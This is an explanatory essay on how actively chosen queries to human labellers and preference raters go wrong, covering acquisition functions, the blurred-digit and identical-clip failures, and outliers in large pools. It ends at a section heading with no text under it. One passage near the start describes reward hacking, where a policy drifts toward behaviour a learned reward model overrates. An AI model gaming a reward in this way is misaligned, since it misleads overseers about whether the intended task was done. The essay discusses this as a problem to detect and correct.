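# How Actively Chosen Questions to Human Overseers Go Wrong

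## How a learner chooses what to ask a person

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm selects the examples that a person will label. The aim is usually to save labelling time, since unlabelled examples are often plentiful but each label takes a person's time. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) cites an estimate that marking up the phonemes in a speech recording can take 400 times as long as the recording itself. An algorithm that finds the most useful examples can spare people much of that work.

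Careful selection can also reduce the amount of annotated data needed for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use this family of methods to fit language models to human preferences, and researchers have also applied it to game-playing programs and simulated robots. People rate or compare examples of a system's behaviour, and their answers train a *reward model*, which predicts how good a behaviour is. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the system's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, to earn high predicted reward. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used uncertainty estimates to pick which language-model responses to annotate, and matched or beat the results from fixed datasets with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data.

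But a search for high-scoring examples can also return examples that no person can answer, that nearly duplicate one another, or that the system will never encounter. How often this happens depends on where the candidates come from and what the score measures.

### The loop

A *query* is an example, or a pair of examples, that a person sees and answers with a label, rating or preference. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a query loop for Atari games and simulated robots. Their queries were pairs of *trajectory segments*, short stretches of states and actions, which people watched as clips one or two seconds long. In general form the loop runs as follows:

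1. Collect or construct a set of candidate queries.
2. Give each candidate a score. The scoring rule is the *acquisition function*.
3. Show the highest-scoring candidates to a person and record the answers.
4. Refit the reward model to all the answers so far.
5. Retrain the policy to maximise the refitted model's predictions.
6. Go back to the start, with a new reward model and usually with new behaviour to ask about.

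Christiano and colleagues ran these steps in parallel, so the policy kept training while people were still answering. A person could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them. Declined pairs were left out of the training data, so an unanswerable query wastes the person's time.

Refitting the reward model requires some assumption about how rewards produce choices, since the person only ever picks a side. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the total predicted rewards of two clips. The probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

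$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded answers as well as possible. The formula uses only the gap, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, and comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of reward. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the same formula for language models, with two responses to the same prompt in place of the two clips.

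Errors in the reward model do their damage when the policy is retrained. An optimiser that maximises predicted reward will drift towards behaviour that the model overrates, if such behaviour exists and the policy can reach it. This leads to *reward hacking*, in which the policy scores highly on a learned or written reward without doing what the person wanted. The usual RLHF pipeline for language models limits this by subtracting a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model. Well-chosen queries address the same problem by correcting the reward model where the policy would otherwise exploit it.

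### Where the candidates come from

The simplest source of queries is a fixed pool of existing examples. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) searches a stored set of trajectories for the pair with the highest score, without running the agent again. Every query then shows something that really occurred, but its relevance depends on who assembled the pool and why.

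Candidate queries can also come from the agent's own behaviour. Christiano and colleagues drew their clips from trajectories the policy produced during training, and *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that selects its most uncertain state–action pairs after each episode. Such queries follow the policy as it changes, but they cannot cover anything the agent has not yet done. This is a problem when the uncertainty concerns a crash, because the agent would have to crash before it could ask about it.

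*Query synthesis* removes that limit by constructing new examples to ask about. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, generated imaginary trajectories with a learned *dynamics model*, a simulator that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Synthesis works very well when no human has to interpret the query. Settles describes a "robot scientist" that designed and ran its own experiments on yeast, where the label was whether a mutant strain grew. It cut the cost of materials 100-fold compared with random experiments. When a person has to provide the label, an unconstrained optimiser may construct a query that means nothing to them.

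### What the scores measure

The oldest family of acquisition functions looks for uncertainty, and its basic measure is *predictive entropy*. If the model gives probability $p$ to one of two answers, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is highest, at 1 bit, when $p$ is one half, and falls to zero as the model becomes sure.

Entropy combines two kinds of uncertainty. A model may assign fifty-fifty odds because it has seen too little data, which is *epistemic* uncertainty. Or the answer may itself be random, for example because two clips are equally good and people pick either. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, and no amount of data removes it. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) cites demonstrations in which entropy-like rules repeatedly query noisy regions for this reason.

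*Ensemble disagreement* is meant to measure only the uncertainty that comes from having too little data. Developers train several models on the same task, for instance on different random samples of the answers, and measure how far their predictions spread. Where there is enough data, the predictions should agree, even if they all rate the possible answers as equally likely. Christiano and colleagues used the variance of the predictions. Houlsby and colleagues derived a closely related score from information theory, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. This difference is the *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the model's parameters from hearing the answer. It is large when each model is confident but their predictions conflict.

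Other scores do not depend on uncertainty. Asking about the behaviour with the highest predicted reward tests directly for reward hacking, since a person can mark down anything the model has overrated. Asking about the behaviour with the lowest predicted reward adds examples of *unsafe states*, which the overseer wants the agent never to enter. An agent trained to do well may rarely visit these states, so examples of them can otherwise be scarce. Novelty scores favour candidates far from what people have already labelled, and they help most early on, when uncertainty estimates are still poor. Reddy and colleagues used all three scores alongside disagreement.

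### Three predictors and three pairs

An invented example shows how much the scores can differ. Three reward models each predict the probability that a person will prefer the first clip of a pair. Pair A is typical of 60% of the agent's current behaviour, pair B of 1%, and pair C of 39%.

| Pair | Predictions | Share of behaviour | Variance | Entropy of the average (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
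|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 | 60% | 0.007 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 | 1% | 0.127 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 39% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Disagreement selects B by a wide margin, as does information gain, while entropy selects C. If all three models predict 0.5 for C because people have compared many such clips and split evenly, one more answer about C may add no information. But the models could also all predict 0.5 because none was trained on anything like C. Disagreement is zero in that case too, so the score doesn't detect that all three models lack relevant data.

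None of these scores uses the column for the share of behaviour. Multiplying the variance by that share gives 0.004 for A and about 0.0013 for B, so A now ranks first, and B would rank above it only if B made up more than about 3% of behaviour. The density-weighted methods that Settles reviews do roughly this, multiplying a candidate's informativeness by its average similarity to the rest of the pool.

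A is not obviously a better question, though, because all three models already score its first clip higher and differ only over how much. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that many selection rules go wrong here by considering how wide the uncertainty about a reward gap is and ignoring where it lies. If the interval is wholly on one side of zero, the better response is already clear, however wide the interval is. They would instead ask next about a pair whose interval includes zero, even if that interval is narrow. Their theory therefore favours near-ties, which seems to support choosing C, but it also assumes that no pair is exactly tied, and answers about an exact tie would never settle on one side.

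### The ideal behind the scores

All of these rules stand in for something else. What the designer would like to know is how much better the system will perform because somebody answered the question. Decision theorists call this the *value of information*. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) gives a compact formula for a query $q$ with possible answers $r$:

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q)=\sum_r P(r\mid q)\,EU^*(P_r)-EU^*(P)$$

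Here $P$ is the learner's current beliefs, $P_r$ is its beliefs after answer $r$, and $EU^*$ is the expected utility of the best decision under given beliefs. If every possible answer would lead to the same decision, the query has no value, no matter how uncertain the learner is about the answer.

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it does not know. The robot has time for four moves, and there are four foods nearby: a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. A rule that reduces uncertainty about rewards evenly would ask about all four. But only two routes could plausibly be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

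Computing the value of information exactly is infeasible in most realistic settings. For each candidate query and each possible answer, the designer would have to refit the reward model, retrain the policy and measure how well the new policy does. With 1,000 candidate pairs and two possible answers to each, choosing a single question would mean training 2,000 policies, and the calculation would still ignore how one question affects the value of the next. Krause and Guestrin (2014) proved in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that even in naive Bayes models, which are among the simplest probabilistic models in use, evaluating such objectives is #P-complete (as hard as a class of counting problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm). Reddy and colleagues add a more basic obstacle, which is that the designer may not know the environment in which the agent will finally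 run and so can't measure its performance there. Christiano and colleagues named the value of information as the ideal and called their own variance rule "a crude approximation".

### Unrepresentative of what?

A query is unrepresentative only relative to some reference distribution. Suppose that pair B shows a car skidding on ice. Skids may be common in the training data if engineers recorded it over a northern winter. But the current policy meets ice in 1% of its driving, so B is rare under its *visitation distribution*, which describes how often the policy reaches each state. The frequency in deployment could be different again, depending on where the buyers live. None of these frequencies determines whether people can judge B, since someone who watches two one-second skids may have no idea which is the better driving. An *off-distribution query* is one that is unlikely under a stated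 reference distribution, and the term means little without one. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, make a similar criticism of information gain on a model's parameters. The score includes no distribution of inputs, so it doesn't measure whether a query is relevant to the cases that the model will have to handle.

Active learning works by skewing the sample, so queries need not match the reference distribution. Settles gives a toy problem with 400 points from two overlapping classes. A classifier trained on 30 random labels reached an accuracy of 0.7, while one trained on the 30 labels that uncertainty sampling chose reached 0.9. The chosen points lay close to the boundary between the classes, where the labels were in doubt. A clearer example is a row of 1,000 points whose labels switch from zero to one at some unknown place. Binary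 search finds the switch with about ten labels, nearly all of them in one small, unrepresentative stretch of the row.

Rare cases can also distinguish between hypotheses that make the same predictions in common ones. Reddy and colleagues use the trolley problem, in which a driver must decide whether to divert a train. When one track is empty, or when the current track already holds fewer people, a driver who minimizes casualties and one who refuses to cause harm actively will choose alike, so labels from these ordinary situations cannot show which driver the person resembles. A query with a few people on the other track and more on the current one does show this, even if the train never meets that situation.

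The skew does cause a statistical problem, because a model fitted to chosen examples minimises its error on the wrong population. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that correct for this by counting an example more when the selection rule was unlikely to pick it. The correction improved linear regression, but it was often useless or harmful in training deep neural networks, apparently because the bias had been reducing overfitting. It also works fully only if every candidate has some chance of selection, which isn't the case when the rule always takes the top-scoring candidate. Farquhar and colleagues suggest adding some randomness to the rule, for example by sometimes picking a candidate uniformly at random.

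## Blurred digits and near-identical drives

A learner can still learn a great deal from a skewed set of questions if people can answer them. But a rule that searches for the point where a person's answer would change risks asking questions they can't answer, because people are least reliable there. Kevin Lang and Eric Baum ran into this problem in 1992 with images of handwritten digits. Robotics researchers had the same problem in the 2010s with pairs of driving clips so alike that users could not tell them apart.

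### Halving the line between a 5 and a 7

Lang and Baum used an algorithm that Baum had published in 1991 for training neural networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit in these networks outputs a one or a zero depending on which side of a flat boundary the input falls. Finding a network that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard even with two hidden units, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Baum proved that this obstacle disappears, for networks with up to four hidden units, if the learner may also construct new inputs and ask for their labels. Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, describe the search for one hidden unit:

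1. Take a positive and a negative example. The network treats them differently, so the boundary of at least one hidden unit must cross the straight line between them.
2. Ask for the label of the midpoint.
3. Keep the half of the line whose ends have different labels, and repeat. Each answer halves the uncertainty about where the boundary crosses.
4. Find more points on the same boundary by stepping a little to the side and searching back to it. If each input consists of *n* numbers, *n* points are enough to solve for the unit's weights.

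This worked well when a computer supplied the labels. On target networks with 200 inputs and 30 hidden units, the method reached 99% accuracy in 1.5 hours. Backpropagation, the usual training method, ran for 150 hours and fitted only 90% of the training data. But the target network could label any point exactly, however close it was to a boundary.

Lang and Baum then had people answer the queries instead, and published the results in 1992 as *Query Learning Can Work Poorly when a Human Oracle Is Used*. An image is a list of pixel brightnesses, so the midpoint of a 5 and a 7 is a pixel-by-pixel average. Ink that the two digits share stays black and the rest fades to grey, like a double exposure. If the person calls this image a 5, the next one is three-quarters 7, and if they call that one a 7, the next is five-eighths 7. Each step discards the half of the remaining line between the two digits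 where the answer seems settled, which contains the images that are easier to name. After ten steps, 1/1,024 of the original line remains. On a 256-level grey scale, a pixel that was black in one digit and white in the other changes by about a quarter of a level along that stretch, so the person is in effect drawing a border between images that look the same.

Two later papers describe what happened. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that a typical question showed a "random-looking blur" midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people's responses were very inconsistent. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) adds that many of the images contained no recognisable character. Both descriptions are brief and qualitative, so they don't show how often the answers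 conflicted.

Bisection works badly when answers are inconsistent. A wrong answer sends the search into the half without the boundary, and it never goes back. If a person is right 90% of the time, the chance of ten right answers in a row is only 35%. A late mistake moves the estimated point very little, but step 4 uses points that lie close together, so small errors in their positions can tilt the fitted boundary a lot. Labelling would also be a lot of work, since at ten questions per point, locating a single hidden unit would take about 2,560 answers for an image of 16 by 16 pixels.

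### Asking only about real examples

One remedy for meaningless constructed images is to ask only about real examples. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner studied a method of this kind, which they called selective sampling, in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (1994), and had published a first version in 1990, before the digit failure. The learner draws unlabelled examples from the real source and asks about one only if it falls in the *region of uncertainty*, where two classifiers could fit all the labels so far and still disagree.

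Computing that region exactly is impractical for a neural network, so Cohn and colleagues approximated it with two networks trained on the same labels. They pushed one to classify as much of the remaining space as possible as positive, and the other to classify as much as possible as negative. The learner then asked about examples on which the two disagreed. In a test of predicting whether an electrical power system was at risk of overload, training on 500 random examples and 2,000 selected ones gave an error rate of 4.21%, compared with 4.82% for 2,500 random examples.

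A simpler version requested labels wherever a single network's output was between 0.1 and 0.9, and it could fail badly. In one task, the positive examples lay inside two separate triangles. When the first random batch missed one triangle, the network confidently classified that area as negative, and ten further rounds of questions concentrated on the other triangle. The two-network version can also save few questions compared with random choice, because with a large network or a high-dimensional input, the region of uncertainty can cover almost the whole input space until learning is nearly complete.

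None of this tested whether people find the selected examples easier to answer. The labels in the power-system task came from solving equations. Freund and colleagues, who analysed a related method, wrote only that using real examples "may avoid" Baum's problem. Their caution seems right, because some real digits are ambiguous, and a rule that selects uncertain examples will tend to pick them. An untidy 5 is still a better question than an average of a 5 and a 7, because whoever wrote it meant a particular digit.

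Filtering real examples has another advantage, which Freund and colleagues illustrate with two unknown thresholds between 0 and 1. Each test case is equally likely to concern either threshold. A question about the middle of either remaining interval gains exactly 1 bit, so a learner that constructs its own questions to maximise information could ask only about the first threshold. By their formulas, ten such questions would leave an error rate of about 17% for a learner that guesses at random within the remaining intervals. Asking five questions about each threshold gains the same 10 bits but lowers the error rate to about 1%. A learner that filters a stream of real cases avoids this imbalance, because cases about the first threshold soon stop being uncertain while uncertain cases about the second keep arriving.

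### Letting people be unsure

Angluin and colleagues kept the constructed questions but changed the assumptions about the answers. In one of their models, a person may reply "I don't know", and the final classifier may then label that input either way. If nobody can tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, either label is acceptable. In a second model, the person may give a wrong answer without any warning. Both models assume that answers are persistent, meaning that repeating a question always gets the same reply. A majority vote over repeated answers therefore can't correct errors, and the learner has to detect them by comparing answers to related questions.

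They found algorithms that still learn certain logical formulas exactly in a reasonable time. Any class of concepts that a learner can master efficiently despite wrong answers, it can also master despite "I don't know" answers, but whether the converse holds was an open question. The running time grows with the number of inputs that people get wrong or cannot label. For images that number would be enormous, since many possible blurs lie between every 5 and every 7. Most of the algorithms also need a second source of help, which checks a proposed classifier and supplies a correct counterexample if it is wrong.

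Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997), in *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, chose assumptions that fit the digits better. They let answers be wrong anywhere near the boundary, but assumed that the classifier will never meet examples from that region. This let them extend one of Baum's algorithms to learn a class bounded by two flat surfaces, even if people mislabel inputs close to either one. The second assumption is roughly true of digits, since most handwriting is legible. It suits preferences less well, because a designer may care a good deal about which of two similar drives is better.

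### Why two identical clips get the top score

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used query synthesis to learn how people want a car to drive. The reward in this line of work is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, distance from the lane centre and distance from other cars. Only the weights are unknown, so the learner keeps a probability distribution over them. It constructs two trajectories and asks which one the person prefers. It chooses the pair whose answer is expected to eliminate the most probability, a method called *volume removal*. In simulated driving, this method found the desired reward faster than methods that were not active or did not synthesise their queries.

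The score is simple to derive. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the learner's predicted probabilities for the two answers, averaged over all the weights it considers plausible. If the person gives answer 1, the learner multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that someone with those weights would have given that answer. A total of $p_1$ remains, so the answer has removed $1-p_1$. The expected removal is then

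$$p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)=1-(p_1^2+p_2^2)$$

This reaches its maximum of 1/2 whenever the prediction is evenly split, whatever the reason for the split.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, noticed that two copies of the same trajectory satisfy this condition perfectly. Someone who must choose between identical clips picks each half the time, whatever their preferences, so the pair scores 1/2, the highest possible score for a pair. The proof also covers questions with $K$ options. The squares of $K$ probabilities that add up to 1 total at least $1/K$, so a question can remove at most $1-1/K$, and a set of identical clips removes exactly that much.

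Volume removal goes wrong here because it measures the probability before the learner rescales it. An answer about identical clips halves the probability of every set of weights, so rescaling the total to 1 returns the learner to its original beliefs, and it has learned 0 bits. If half of the plausible weights definitely favour the first clip and the other half definitely favour the second, the answer also removes a volume of 1/2, but it rules out half of the hypotheses, so the learner gains 1 bit.

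Bıyık and colleagues argue that the 2017 method worked because its optimiser was imperfect. The search for a good pair has many local optima, and the software usually stopped at one of them before it reached the highest-scoring pair, which was useless as a question, so a more powerful optimiser could have made the questions worse.

Pairs that differ only slightly are nearly as bad. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that has to learn how fast its owner likes to merge, anywhere between 20 and 30 mph. To cut the range in half, it asks whether they would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph. This repeats the digit search in one dimension, except that both options are now recognisable and the person can't tell them apart.

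### Subtracting the person's own uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues proposed replacing volume removal with information gain. Write $\omega$ for the unknown weights, $q$ for the answer and $H$ for entropy. The expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights is

$$I(\omega;q)=H(\omega)-\mathbb{E}_q\left[H(\omega\mid q)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{P(\omega\mid q)}{P(\omega)}\right]$$

By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the logarithm equals $P(q\mid\omega)/P(q)$. Substituting it gives

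$$I(\omega;q)=H(q)-\mathbb{E}_\omega\left[H(q\mid\omega)\right]$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty, since someone who knows their preferences may waver between two similar clips. The difference is the score that Houlsby and colleagues had derived. A question that the person would answer at random scores zero, so the method needs no separate bonus for easy questions. Computing the score takes about as much work as computing the volume removed.

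Four invented pairs show how the two rules differ.

| Pair | Predictions of the plausible weights | Volume removed | Learner's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | All give 50% to clip 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Near-tie | Half give 60%, half give 40% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Clean, uneven split | 80% are sure of clip 1, 20% of clip 2 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
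| Clean, even split | Half are sure of clip 1, half of clip 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Volume removal gives the identical pair the same score as the clean, even split, and a higher score than the uneven split, which is far more useful. The near-tie has some value, but a learner would need at least 35 such answers to gain as much as from one answer to the clean, even split.

### Trials with simulated and real users

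Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two rules on 100 simulated users, each with randomly drawn weights. They used four tasks: an abstract control problem, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches for a target among obstacles. In every task, the learner chose from 500,000 random pairs. The estimated weights aligned with the true ones faster under information gain in all four.

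The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers, meaning they chose the clip with the lower true reward less often, under information gain than under volume removal, especially early on. The advantage over random pairs was slight. Information gain's questions therefore seem easier mostly because the method no longer selects for hard ones, and only slightly because it finds unusually easy ones.

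In a variant, the users could also answer "About Equal". This helped volume removal, because identical clips no longer get the highest possible score, though they still come close. Under the simulation settings, the model gives an identical pair a 46% chance of "About Equal" and a 27% chance for each clip. The volume formula then gives the pair a score of 0.64, and the maximum for three possible answers is 0.67. Information gain still performed better than volume removal.

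A non-answer can be informative, although Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that people declined to compare. Bıyık and colleagues tried both discarding and using "About Equal" replies. Using them sped up learning in three of the four tasks and had very little effect in the fourth. An "About Equal" reply indicates that the two rewards are close together, which rules out any weights that would put them far apart. Someone who declines because they cannot understand a clip gives no information about whether the rewards are close, so an interface with a single button for both reasons mixes up two different answers.

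The user studies tested the same rules on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve answered questions about a physical Fetch robot. Everyone saw 15 pairs of trajectories from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced which pair, and had to choose one from each pair. After each choice, they rated how easy it had been on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

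Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that people said they could not distinguish, and information gain produced significantly fewer in the driving and tossing tasks. After those two tasks, participants watched one behaviour optimised for each of the two learned rewards and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The samples were small, and participants had ranked the features by importance beforehand to encourage consistency, which probably made their answers more reliable than those of ordinary users.

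Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, found a larger gap on a harder problem. Their simulated users came in pairs with different preferences, and each question asked one of the pair to rank six trajectories. In a simulated lunar landing, volume removal did worse than choosing questions at random. Information gain needed about 35% less data than random choice to reach the same final performance, and about 60% less than volume removal. In a follow-up with 24 people, which left out volume removal because it had already done worse than random choice, nine or ten questions chosen by information gain matched the final result of 15 random ones. Bıyık and Sadigh worked on all of these comparisons, so the results are not independent, but Sadigh also co-wrote the 2017 paper whose method did worse.

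Information gain has weaker support in theory than in experiments. The 2019 paper claimed that greedily picking the best question at each step comes provably close to the best possible sequence. The 2020 journal paper says greedy information gain has no such guarantee, and Myers and colleagues note that in contrived cases it can do much worse than the optimum. Volume removal does have a guarantee, but only for the volume removed, which identical clips maximise.

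Bıyık and colleagues also gave each question a penalty and had the learner stop when even the best question's penalty would exceed its value. The penalty can represent the time a person needs to answer, or how hard the options are to compare. One version favours pairs that differ mainly in a single feature, such as speed, on the theory that people find these easier to interpret. In simulations with 100 users, the stopping rule ended the questioning close to the best moment.

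### What information gain assumes about people

Information gain protects against unanswerable questions only through the second term of its formula, which the learner has to calculate from a model of the person. Freund and colleagues, for example, assumed that labels contain no noise. The person's uncertainty is then always zero, and information gain reduces to the learner's own entropy. Under that assumption, the blur halfway between a 5 and a 7 scores a full bit if the learner thinks the boundary is equally likely to lie on either side of it. To avoid such questions, Lang and Baum would have needed both information gain and a realistic model of how people label blurs.

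The robot experiments used the Bradley–Terry formula, in which people become more reliable as the gap in reward grows. The estimated value of a question depends heavily on how quickly their reliability increases. Suppose that half the plausible weights put clip 1 ahead by one unit of reward and the other half put clip 2 ahead by one. Under the formula, people would choose the better clip 73% of the time, and their answer would provide 0.16 bits of information on average. If the designer assumes that people are five times as sensitive to reward, the estimate rises to 0.94 bits. A learner that overestimates its users' sensitivity will therefore tend to choose pairs that they find hard to tell apart again.

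One solution is to estimate these quantities for each user. Bıyık and colleagues simulated people with different thresholds for noticing a difference, and the learner did better when given the threshold in advance. Even without the threshold, offering "About Equal" beat forcing a choice. Estimating the threshold separately requires much more computation for each question. This is a practical concern because participants in one of their robot studies already complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each new question under volume removal.

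The formula also treats a small gap in reward as the only thing that makes a comparison hard. If a pair of incomprehensible clips has a large predicted gap, the score counts it as easy, which matters for methods that synthesise whole driving scenes. The score can also miss the difficulty of judging a clip that is too short or whose important event happens off screen. Missing features can also cause errors. If passengers dislike jerky steering and no feature records it, the model may predict a confident answer where people are torn, or a tie where they have a strong preference. Even an easy question can mislead the person who answers it. The 2020 paper cites later work by Habibian and colleagues, who found that questions chosen for information gain may make people think the robot has not understood what it has in fact learned.

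Researchers still disagree about whether a learner should avoid near-ties. Zhao and Jun argue for asking about them, which makes sense if the order matters and there are enough answers to average out the noise. A learner that can ask one user only 15 questions won't have enough. And if that user can't perceive the difference between 24.9 and 25.1 mph, more questions won't help, because the answers will depend on something other than the speed.

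## Outliers and irrelevant examples in a large pool

A question can waste people's time even when they answer it easily and correctly. The model may be unable to learn from the answer, or may learn something irrelevant to its job. Large pools contain many such examples, and a rule that picks the highest-scoring examples in a pool can be very good at finding them.

### Questions that the models could not learn from

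Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested active learning on visual question answering and found almost no benefit. In this task, a model receives an image and a question about it and picks an answer from a fixed list. The two largest of their four datasets were GQA, with 900,000 questions and 1,842 possible answers, and VQA-2, with 400,000 questions and 3,130 possible answers. Active learning had previously succeeded mostly on smaller problems, so they also made two small datasets from VQA-2, one about sports and one about food, with 20 possible answers each.

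They trained five models, ranging from logistic regression to LXMERT, a large transformer already trained on images paired with text. They compared eight ways of selecting questions: random choice, three methods that favoured questions on which the model was uncertain, three that favoured questions unlike those already labelled, and BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), the usual name for information gain about a model's parameters. No people took part, because the datasets already contained the answers.

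On VQA-2, no selection rule beat random choice, even when the model started with labels for half the pool. On GQA, the rules did as well as random choice or slightly worse. On the sports dataset, one rule slightly beat random choice with one model, but the rules did worse than random choice with LXMERT.

Other fields have had similar failures. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review, describes a comparison of seven rules for choosing which environmental sound recordings to label. One of the rules never beat random choice. The review also warns against using a single random run as a baseline, because results for random choice have varied by up to 13% between studies that used the same data and settings.

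To find the cause, Karamcheti and colleagues trained models on the whole pool and recorded the models' confidence in the correct answer on each pass through the data. For 25–30% of the examples, this confidence was low and hardly changed. The researchers looked at 100 of these examples, chosen at random from VQA-2 and GQA, and every one belonged to a recognisable group. The VQA-2 questions were about text in the image, such as the first word on a black car, or needed outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol. The GQA questions needed several steps of reasoning or had more than one right answer, such as what is on a shelf that holds several things. The paper calls these groups *collective outliers*, meaning examples that differ from the rest of the data but resemble one another.

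Most of these questions are easy for a person, such as reading a word on a car. But these models could not read text, so a correct label for one such image helped little with the next. The selection rules still kept choosing these questions. Questions about text kept getting high uncertainty scores because the models could not read. BALD compared predictions from the same network with different parts randomly switched off, and these predictions often disagreed about the outliers. The rules that favoured unfamiliar examples also kept choosing the outliers, which continued to look new because the model never learned to represent them well.

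Karamcheti and colleagues then removed some of the pool and ran the selection rules again. With half of the pool removed, the rules were up to two or three times as efficient with labels as random choice. The advantage was smaller with 25% removed, and smaller still with 10%. This is good evidence that the outliers had made the rules perform worse, though removing them may not explain all of the gain. Outliers made up at most 30% of the pool, so the discarded half must also have contained many ordinary examples. The researchers discarded the examples with the lowest product of confidence and variability, and an example that is easy for a model from the start can also score low on that measure.

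The procedure needs a label for every example in the pool, so it can diagnose the problem but can't reduce the amount of labeling. *Smart Cuts* (2025) tested a more practical version on software that detects vulnerable code. It identified hard-to-learn examples in one part of a dataset and used them to guide selection in another part. Over ten rounds, the better of its two methods had an average F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) about 62% higher than that of random selection.

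The pools for visual question answering also came with questions already written. *Cost-efficient Active Learning for Referring Image Segmentation and Grounding* (2026) calls this setting unrealistic, because raw images come without questions, which are expensive to write. Even a rule that beat random choice on VQA-2 would therefore have saved only the cost of the answers.

### Information about parameters and about predictions

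Bickford Smith and colleagues cite the result on visual question answering in support of their criticism that BALD takes no account of which inputs the model will have to handle. BALD is the same information gain as in the driving and robot experiments, here for a candidate $x$ with unknown label $y$ and a model with parameters $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{BALD}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid x)}\big[H[p(\theta)]-H[p(\theta\mid x,y)]\big]$$

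Their extreme example is a model of a curve in which knowing the value at one point gives no information about the value at a distant point. The learner needs to predict the curve between 0 and 1, but it asks about the points $M, 2M, \dots, M^2$. As $M$ grows, the points move further apart and each answer gives information about a different stretch of the curve. Each answer adds about 0.35 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so the total information grows without limit, while the information about the curve between 0 and 1 falls to zero.

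Their alternative, *expected predictive information gain* (EPIG), requires the designer to state a target distribution $p_*(x_*)$ of the inputs on which the model has to make predictions:

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{p_*(x_*)\,p(y\mid x)}\big[H[p(y_*\mid x_*)]-H[p(y_*\mid x_*,x,y)]\big]$$

This is how much an answer about $x$ is expected to reduce uncertainty about the label $y_*$ of a randomly drawn target input. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to a score that David MacKay proposed in 1992.

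An invented example with two unrelated regions shows how BALD and EPIG differ. Each region has one unknown value with a Gaussian prior of variance $v$, and each answer is that value plus noise of variance 1. The BALD score is $\tfrac12\ln(1+v)$. The EPIG score is the region's share of use times $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho=v/(v+1)$ is the correlation between an answer now and a future answer in the same region.

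| Region | Share of use | Prior variance | BALD (nats) | EPIG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 1 | 0.35 | 0.142 |
| B | 1% | 4 | 0.80 | 0.005 |

BALD selects B first, and EPIG selects A. One answer about B cuts its variance from 4 to 0.8, which is below A's, so BALD selects A next and then alternates between the two. Half of BALD's questions therefore concern B, which accounts for 1% of use. EPIG selects A eight times before it first selects B. After ten questions, the remaining variance, averaged over use, is 0.17 under BALD and 0.11 under EPIG. In region B alone, however, it is 0.19 under BALD and 0.80 under EPIG.

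### Tests on messy pools

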